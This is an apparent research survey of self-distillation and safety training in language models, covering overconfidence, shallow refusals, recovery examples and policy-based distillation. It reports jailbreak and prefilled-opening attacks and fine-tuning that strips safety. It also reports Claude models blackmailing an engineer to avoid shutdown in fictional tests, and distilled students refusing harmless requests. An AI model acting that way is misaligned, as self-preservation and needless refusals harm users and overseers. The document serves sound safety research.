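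The training signal is often strongest on tokens where it helps little. The score of a token $a$, $\log\pi(a\mid x,s)-\log\pi(a\mid x)$, measures how much seeing the solution $s$ to problem $x$ raises that token's probability. It is high for words the solution makes predictable and low for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which someone who has the answer doesn't need to write. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the disagreement between teacher and student was concentrated near the start of the response. On programming tasks, *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* reports that the point of greatest disagreement was in text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments, in 45 to 71 percent of cases, and was the main cause of the program's failure in at most 8.9 percent.

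Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how extra information changes the way a model writes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

| What the model could see | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
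|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of its own. With answers it had written unaided, its score on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent. With answers it had written while looking at the solution, the score fell to 20.2 percent. Although all the answers were correct, the model learned from the second set to write as if it already knew the solution.

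Training on the student's own text did not solve this. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions cut the AIME 2024 score by about 40 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Penalizing the ten words directly during reinforcement learning also lowered the score, though by less, which is good evidence that losing expressions of doubt is part of the cause. The same loss did no harm on narrow tasks, where the student always faces the same kind of problem and has less need to express doubt. In chemistry, where the questions came from six main types, earlier experiments had found that self-distillation made answers both shorter and more accurate.

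### How much knowledge the solution passes on

The solution's content may matter less than how it changes the model's way of responding. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that the correctness of the worked solution mostly did not matter, although it mattered a lot in supervised fine-tuning. In experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, a Qwen3 student gained 1.8 points after 100 training steps when its teacher had no solution, 1.7 when the teacher had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when the teacher had a polished solution. The teacher in these runs reasoned at length while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from that difference even when the teacher had no extra information.

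He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that the standard method works by moving the student away from its teacher. The method caps how much each word can add to the loss, and a word above the cap stops contributing to the gradient. Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "wait" 0.2, the informed teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and "so" exceeds the cap. By their formula, the effective target for "wait" becomes $0.1+0.9\times 0.2=0.28$, so training makes hesitation more likely even though the teacher gives "wait" a lower probability than the student does.

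Their experiments fit this account. Without the cap, a 1.7-billion-parameter student moved toward its teacher and wrote shorter answers, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 percent. With the cap, an 8-billion-parameter student moved away from its teacher, and its score rose from 26.3 to 49.6 percent. When He and colleagues deliberately trained that student to move away, it scored about 73 percent, and it still scored 71.5 percent when the teacher was given the solution to an unrelated problem. All these students had thinking mode switched off, so, as in Ding and Zhang's experiments, much of the gain probably came from relearning to reason at length. Whether self-distillation suppresses or encourages doubt can therefore depend on a detail of the loss unrelated to honesty.

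### Does self-distillation make students overconfident?

Words of doubt in a model's reasoning differ from the confidence it reports to a user. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reported confidence by having models end each answer with a number between 0 and 1. A teacher that has seen a correct demonstration reports a confidence near 1, and the loss trains the student to do the same. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The corrected version replaces the teacher's confidence with an estimate of the student's own success rate.

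| Task and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 |
| Science, self-distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 |
| Science, corrected version | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| Tool use, before | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 |
| Tool use, corrected version | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 |

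Self-distillation raised confidence in all eight combinations of model, task and method that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed every time. The students were badly overconfident before training and remained so. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse.

The clearer harm is that a student's confidence can stop helping users tell which answers to check. In the tool-use test, the student rated almost every answer close to 1, so the chance that a right answer received a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09. The same measure rose in two of the other three comparisons.

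### What the teacher would need to know about the student

To pass on honesty, a teacher has to know what the student knows. The corrected version in the last table obtains this by testing the student:

1. The student answers a question several times without help. Eight attempts were enough in the experiments.
2. A verifier counts how many of the answers are right.
3. The program writes that share into the student's answer as its confidence, and into the teacher's prompt as well.
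4. Ordinary self-distillation continues on the edited answer.

If the student gets three of eight attempts right, it learns to report a confidence of about 0.38, however sure the teacher is. The better calibration partly carried over to new subjects. After training on tool use, the corrected student had an average calibration error of 0.36 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.60 for ordinary self-distillation. Gekhman and colleagues apply the same principle when they relabel questions the student never answers correctly with "I don't know".

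Knowing the student also helps a teacher pass on skills. Across 16 kinds of extra information, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that how much the information helped the teacher was a poor predictor of how much the student gained. Whether it changed the scores at the student's mistakes was a better predictor. Robert and Qader describe a test by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. That teacher's student scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher saw the standard solution.

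These methods need a verifier, and few open-ended questions have one. Without one, a developer can measure how often the student's attempts agree, but a student that repeats the same false belief eight times will look certain. The student also can't learn from a success rate what to do when it doesn't know something. The parcel student should ask for the tracking number, but its teacher never needs to ask, like the medical assistant that reads patients' records. Hiding the record from the teacher would fix that case, but a fact stored in a large model's weights is hard to hide.

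The right labels also depend on the student and change as it learns. A fixed dataset that uses "I don't know" as the label for just the questions one model can't answer will train a weaker model to make up answers and a stronger one to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. On-policy training at least generates attempts that would show what the current student can answer, but the standard loss compares them only with what the teacher would have output.

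## Whether copied safety survives mistakes and further training

Most safety tests check whether a student refuses a harmful request at the outset. A student that does so can still begin an unsafe answer, by chance or because a user tricked it, without having learned to stop partway through. Further training for an unrelated purpose may also unintentionally weaken its refusals.

Copying clean refusals does little to teach a student to stop an unsafe answer it has already started, because a teacher that refuses in its first sentence never demonstrates breaking off halfway. This is the usual compounding error, except that an attacker can cause the first mistake on purpose.

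### Refusals that rest on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a model's replies begin. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1 percent of the answers were harmful. Pretraining had already taught the model how refusals continue, so safety training could score well just by making the opening words more likely.

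In harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model would continue it much as the base model would.

The chance of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{unsafe opening})\times P(\text{continuing}\mid\text{unsafe opening})$$

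An ordinary safety test measures only how often a model both starts a harmful reply and continues it. A model that starts one in a thousand replies harmfully and then always continues would score 0.1 percent, which looks excellent. But some services let users write the first words of the model's reply, so a user can guarantee a harmful start. The Llama chat model continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when given the first 40.

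On-policy training doesn't automatically fix this. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on its own replies, but a model that has learned to refuse almost never produces an unsafe opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for continuing one. The same applies to on-policy distillation. A student that opens unsafely once in a thousand replies would produce only about ten unsafe openings in 10,000 training replies. Most of its practice at breaking off unsafe replies comes early in training, while it is still unsafe.

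### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples themselves. Each of their 256 *recovery examples* consisted of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal directly followed the request in training. The other half, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model learned to stop the harmful text without learning to write it. As in DAgger, the examples pair a bad state with the right action, although here the researchers chose the states. They also trained the model on its own original answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its other behavior.

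| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimized to make the model agree | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The examples read oddly because the refusal interrupts a sentence without any transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a tidier method, in which the model learns a command that deletes a chosen number of its latest tokens. Its training data contain safety violations inserted into otherwise coherent text.

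*Self-ReSET* (2026) raises the question of which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from. Many methods use flawed reasoning prepared in advance, which may not resemble the model's own mistakes. This concern applies the older argument for on-policy training to safety. Training on the model's own mistakes helps it recover when it goes wrong unaided, while prepared examples can help when an attacker starts an answer that the model would never have begun.

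Models may already have much of the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they got longer. The state at the marker was also far more informative than the state at the answer's own last token, so the model apparently detects harm that its next words do not reflect.

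### How further training weakens refusals

Safety behavior that depends on a few tokens is also easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful answers, and after six updates the success rate of attacks on the model had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The loss, its gradients and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens.

Harmless data can have a similar, weaker effect. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the rate to 23.4 percent, on database queries to 15.4 percent, and on math problems to only 3.3 percent. A Gemma model barely changed in any of the three cases. When the researchers penalized large changes to the first five tokens, the rate was 3.2 percent for both summaries and database queries, and the model learned these tasks almost as well as before. But this protects a model only if the person fine-tuning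 it applies the penalty.

Recovery examples also gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning. Models trained on them remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Copying a teacher that was safe from pretraining

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Native Safety Travel?* whether a student can inherit safety that lasts. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues had made safe during pretraining. Maini's group scored web documents for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones as safe text with more context, and turned the worst into educational articles and into dialogues that end in a refusal. Shang, Zhang and colleagues call the resulting disposition *native safety*.

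The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained it with both on-policy and off-policy distillation, using prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data. In the on-policy version, replies were limited to 256 tokens. Distillation made up 70 percent of the loss, and supervised training on conversations, including examples of safe behavior, made up the other 30 percent. Students trained only on those conversations served as the baseline for ordinary safety training.

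The researchers also distilled a student on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety training. They tested every model on four collections of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column shows the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Attack success before math training | Attack success after | Ability |
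|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| On-policy copy of a conventionally trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy copy of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| On-policy copy of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

The two copies of the safety-pretrained teacher were almost equally safe before the math training, so testing them only then would have given a developer no reason to prefer one. After the training, the off-policy copy complied with harmful requests about three times as often as the on-policy copy and was no safer than a student that had never learned from that teacher. The on-policy copy was the safest student on all four collections.

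The test used enough requests that chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. The differences among the three students at 14 to 16 percent are too small to interpret. But Shang and colleagues give one figure per method and don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The student also avoided the teacher's main weakness. SafeLM scored 26.6 percent on a broad knowledge test with four options per question, barely better than guessing, while its on-policy student scored 48.4 percent. Distilling only on safety-related prompts probably helped, because those prompts rarely involve the other subjects that the teacher knows little about.

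### Is it the text or the divergence?

The on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of on-policy data from that of the divergence. The divergence could account for part of the result. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the slope with respect to the student's logit for that word is about 0.30 under forward KL and about 1.27 under reverse KL. At that position, reverse KL pushes the harmful word down about four times as hard.

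The training text may also matter, since only on-policy training lets SafeLM correct the student's own unsafe passages. To illustrate this, Shang and colleagues looked at positions where the original SmolLM2 had produced harmful words. On-policy distillation reduced the probability of those words almost as much as safety pretraining had, and far more than off-policy distillation did. But they show only five words, chosen because the teacher and the on-policy student both suppress them strongly, so the selection favors the on-policy student.

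If the student has learned to avoid harmful words throughout an answer, math training that disturbs its opening words would do less damage to its safety. Researchers could test this by having both the on-policy and offline students continue unsafe openings after the math training. To separate the effect of the training text from that of the divergence, they would need two more students, one trained on its own text with forward KL and one trained on the teacher's text with reverse KL.

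The comparison between teachers is cleaner. Both on-policy students trained on text they wrote themselves, but only the one that learned from the safety-pretrained teacher kept most of its safety. On-policy distillation can apparently pass on a teacher's durable safety, but does not create it.

### Larger students and harsher tests

Shang and colleagues also used the same small teacher to train two larger Llama models. Because the Llama models divide text into tokens differently from the teacher, the researchers first grouped the tokens into matching stretches of text, much as Tang and Yen did. Where the two vocabularies shared a token, they compared its probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats student and teacher symmetrically. For the remaining tokens, they compared only the sorted lists of probabilities.

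| Student | Training | Attack success before math training | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, tokens matched by position | 1.05% | 23.58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, tokens grouped by text | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy, tokens grouped by text | 0.44% | 11.86% |

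Relative to ordinary safety training, on-policy distillation cut the final attack success rate by 64 percent for SmolLM2, but by only 38 percent for the 3B Llama and 29 percent for the 8B Llama. On one of the four collections, the distilled 8B model did slightly worse than the baseline. Still, the Llama students gained some durability without reverse KL, which suggests that reverse KL does not fully explain SmolLM2's gain. There was no off-policy Llama student for comparison.

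Matching tokens by position left the 3B student worse than ordinary safety training did. After the first word that the two models split into different tokens, this method compares probabilities for unrelated pieces of text.

The advantage disappeared when enough of the later training data was harmful. The researchers replaced part of the math data with unsafe answers and tested the SmolLM2 students on 500 questions from the same source as those answers. This test used different questions and a different judge, so its rates are higher than those above. With no harmful data, the on-policy copy complied 21.4 percent of the time and the conventionally trained student 38.4 percent. With 10 percent harmful data, the rates were 51.0 and 57.4 percent, and from 20 percent onward the two students differed little. The safety-pretrained model still complied 23.2 percent of the time with 20 percent harmful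 data. The student therefore inherited some protection against accidental damage but almost none against someone deliberately trying to remove its safety.

Two smaller experiments suggest that the approach works beyond refusals in text. In the first, a model that handles images and text learned from the text-only SafeLM. Training on science questions then raised its attack success rate from 0 to 8.8 percent, compared with a rise from 0 to 33.3 percent for a model given conventional safety training. In the second, the teacher's developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. The student answered 31.3 percent of questions on that subject correctly before math training and 32.0 percent after. A model that had undergone a conventional method of erasing knowledge started lower, at 28.1 percent, but rose to 36.3 percent. Neither experiment included an off-policy copy, so they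 support the choice of teacher more than the choice of on-policy training.

### A model as its own teacher under a written policy

Very few safety-pretrained teachers exist. An option that takes fewer resources is to give a model a written safety policy, then train the same model to behave as it did with the policy, but without seeing it. This is on-policy self-distillation, with the written policy as the teacher's extra information. The student lacks only an instruction, not a fact about the world, so it can in principle learn to do everything the teacher does.

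Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use the following procedure:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The program generates one answer to each request with the policy and one without, and measures how much more probable the second is under the student.
3. It keeps the requests where this difference is largest, because the policy changes the model's behavior most there.
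4. On-policy self-distillation with reverse KL trains the student on the requests that remain.

Fifty updates were enough for general safety. The table compares the resulting model with the original model, the original model given the policy with every request, and a model trained by SFT on safe answers. "Attacks" is the average success rate on four tests, two with plain harmful requests and two with *jailbreaks*, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. "Answered" is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers.

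| Version | Llama 3B attacks | Answered | Qwen 7B attacks | Answered | Qwen 14B attacks | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 92.0% | 31.5% | 94.4% | 23.9% | 96.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2% | 68.8% | 19.3% | 85.2% | 7.5% | 82.4% |
| SFT | 5.6% | 73.2% | 8.0% | 81.6% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 88.8% | 3.0% | 90.4% |

PolicyAlign's advantage over SFT was about one percentage point or less on attacks but 7 to 17 points on harmless requests. SFT also lowered the 7B model's average on three knowledge and reasoning tests from 43.8 to 38.0, while PolicyAlign left it at 44.6. But the SFT answers came from a different, stronger model, so the comparison changes both the teacher and the method. Wu and colleagues tested only single requests, not longer conversations, and did not report whether the safety survives later fine-tuning.

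### How a student can be safer than its prompted teacher

All three PolicyAlign students were safer than the model with the policy in its prompt. A perfect copy of a fixed teacher would be exactly as safe as that model. One reason the students were safer is that the teacher improves during training, because after every update its weights move 1 percent of the way toward the student's.

A rough estimate of how much the moving teacher can add assumes that the policy always shifts the log-odds of a harmful answer by $\delta$ and that the student always matches the teacher immediately. The teacher's weights then move by $0.01\,\delta$ per update, or $0.5\,\delta$ after 50 updates, and the student ends up at $1.5\,\delta$. For the 7B model, the prompt alone lowered the rate from 31.5 to 19.3 percent, so $\delta$ is about −0.66, and a shift of $1.5\,\delta$ would bring the rate to about 15 percent.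 The student reached 7 percent, so the moving teacher cannot explain the whole drop.

The choice of training requests explains much of the student's advantage over the prompted model on jailbreaks. With the policy in its prompt, the 7B model had attack success rates of 33 and 43 percent on the two jailbreak tests. After PolicyAlign training, the rates were 26 and 28 percent with randomly chosen requests, and 12 and 16 percent with the most policy-sensitive ones. On plain harmful requests, the prompted model was already almost as safe as the student. The student probably resists jailbreaks better because its trained behavior doesn't depend on a written policy, which can lose influence when the same prompt contains a jailbreak.

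A moving teacher also removes a natural stopping point. Training continues to reinforce the policy's effects, including any excess caution, until the policy no longer changes the model's behavior. After 50 updates, the share of harmless requests that the 7B student answered was 5.6 percentage points lower than the original model's, and longer training could lower it further.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, kept the teacher fixed, which makes the quality of its instruction more important. They measured each instruction's *flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which it turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. For each of three models, they trained students with three instructions, with flip rates from 9 to 78 percent, and a higher flip rate always produced a safer student. Three instructions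 per model is a small sample, but the result makes sense because an instruction that rarely changes the teacher's behavior gives the student little to learn.

### Offline and on-policy versions of self-distillation

Fu and colleagues also ran one of the closest offline comparisons, against an existing method called ThinkSafe. In ThinkSafe, the model writes refusals under a safety instruction, a classifier removes the unsafe ones, and the model trains on the rest by SFT. Fu and colleagues trained on requests from the same dataset but used on-policy self-distillation instead.

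Across five models, the on-policy students gave harmful answers 4.7 percentage points less often on average than the offline students, refused fewer harmless requests, and scored 3.0 points higher on reasoning tests. For the largest Qwen3 model, however, the offline student was slightly less harmful. The two methods also use different losses and probably different teacher instructions, since Fu and colleagues chose their own instruction from 30 candidates but reproduced ThinkSafe as published.

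Their attack tests are directly relevant to recovery. In the first attack below, the attacker supplies an unsafe opening. In the second, a language model keeps revising the request based on the student's answers.

| Model | Unsafe opening, offline | Unsafe opening, on-policy | Revised requests, offline | Revised requests, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 2.3% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
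| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

On-policy training helped every model recover from unsafe openings, even though nobody wrote recovery examples. This is probably because the students started out unsafe. Before training, the smallest complied with 83 percent of the requests in one test, so many of its early training answers would have begun unsafely, and the instructed teacher supplied the correction. A student that already refused reliably would have had less practice recovering.

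Against revised requests, on-policy training gave worse results in three of the five models. The teacher's instruction mostly affected the first ten tokens of an answer, and its influence had faded by about the thirtieth. A teacher like this can correct a bad opening but may not help much once an unsafe answer is well under way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision early but makes it more explicit by training the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers.

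### When the written policy makes the teacher too cautious

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that a set of written principles, often called a *constitution*, can damage the teacher. When they gave one to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that handles images and text, the model's answers became shorter, less varied and more likely to be refusals. Reverse KL then concentrated the student on this narrow style. The student scored 99.5 percent on one safety test, up from 68.6 percent, but on another set of requests, judges rated it more helpful than the original model only 25 percent of the time.

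In one example, a user asked how circuses train elephants. The original model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive. The distilled student said it couldn't help, then criticized the practice. It had learned the policy's caution without learning which requests call for it. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain kept most of the helpfulness, but the student was then hardly safer than the original model.

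Wen and colleagues address this by first retraining the teacher on a mixture of its own ordinary answers, with the constitution in the prompt, and safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model rephrased. A student distilled from this teacher won 77.8 percent of comparisons with the original model on safety and 81.3 percent on helpfulness. The method is sensitive to its settings, and training the teacher for five passes instead of two lowered the student's safety win rate to 55.7 percent.

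Wen and colleagues also report that this student surpassed its teacher, but they tested the teacher without the constitution that was in its prompt when it taught the student. The result therefore doesn't show that the student was safer than the teacher it learned from. In their standard on-policy run, which used no constitution, the student stayed close to its teacher. SFT had lowered that teacher's score on a test of safety in context from 68.9 to 60.5 percent, and the student also scored 60.5 percent.

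### Offline data that changed behavior elsewhere

Offline training can produce broad improvements in safety if the examples are good enough. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its Claude models less likely to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, which some had done in fictional scenarios. The researchers traced the behavior mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the scenarios had the model act through tools.

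Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote the answers, and a filter kept only those in which it behaved well. Misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then had Claude answer similar scenarios under an extra instruction, such as one to be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, Claude's actions were equally acceptable, but it more often explained the ethical reasons for them. Misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, or 1 percent with more data.

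This second dataset is the offline counterpart of PolicyAlign, since the model given an instruction teaches the same model without it. Comparing the datasets also shows that an example teaches more than the good action it contains. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons caused the difference. Alternatively, the instruction may have changed the answers in less visible ways, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

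In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude itself never faced a temptation. Claude drafted an answer following an instruction, and then a second copy, given the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, rewrote it.

| Training data | How Claude produced the answers | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
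| Scenarios like the tests | Unaided, then filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests | Under an extra instruction, then filtered | 30 million | 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests | Under an extra instruction, then filtered | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | Under an instruction, then rewritten | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | The same, without the rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

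The datasets differed more in how well their effects carried over to new situations. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall in that audit. Anthropic had used the test-like scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

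Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote much of the data in these experiments, was a flawed teacher that misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. But it gave good advice about other people's dilemmas, especially when it could consult the constitution and revise. A developer can therefore get good examples from an imperfect teacher by choosing situations in which it behaves well. On-policy distillation allows less of this choice, because the teacher has to respond to whatever the student has written. The experiments did not include on-policy distillation, so they don't show which approach would have worked better with the same instructions.

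In one variation, which resembles recovery training, the researchers placed well-behaved answers after an instruction to stop at nothing and trained the model on both together. This lowered misbehavior further, perhaps because the model was trained to behave well from a bad starting point.

### What kind of further training each method survived

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the benefit would survive training that is neutral toward safety, like Shang and colleagues' math training,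 or training that discourages it, like their harmful data.

The documents also resemble the rewritten articles in SafeLM's pretraining data, which produced the most durable safety in Shang and colleagues' experiments. Yet their off-policy student trained on SafeLM's responses to prompts from those data, and one pass through a set of math problems removed its advantage. Evidently, text of this kind does not make safety durable in every amount and at every stage of training. Anyone relying on offline safety data would therefore need to repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning that the model's users are likely to do.
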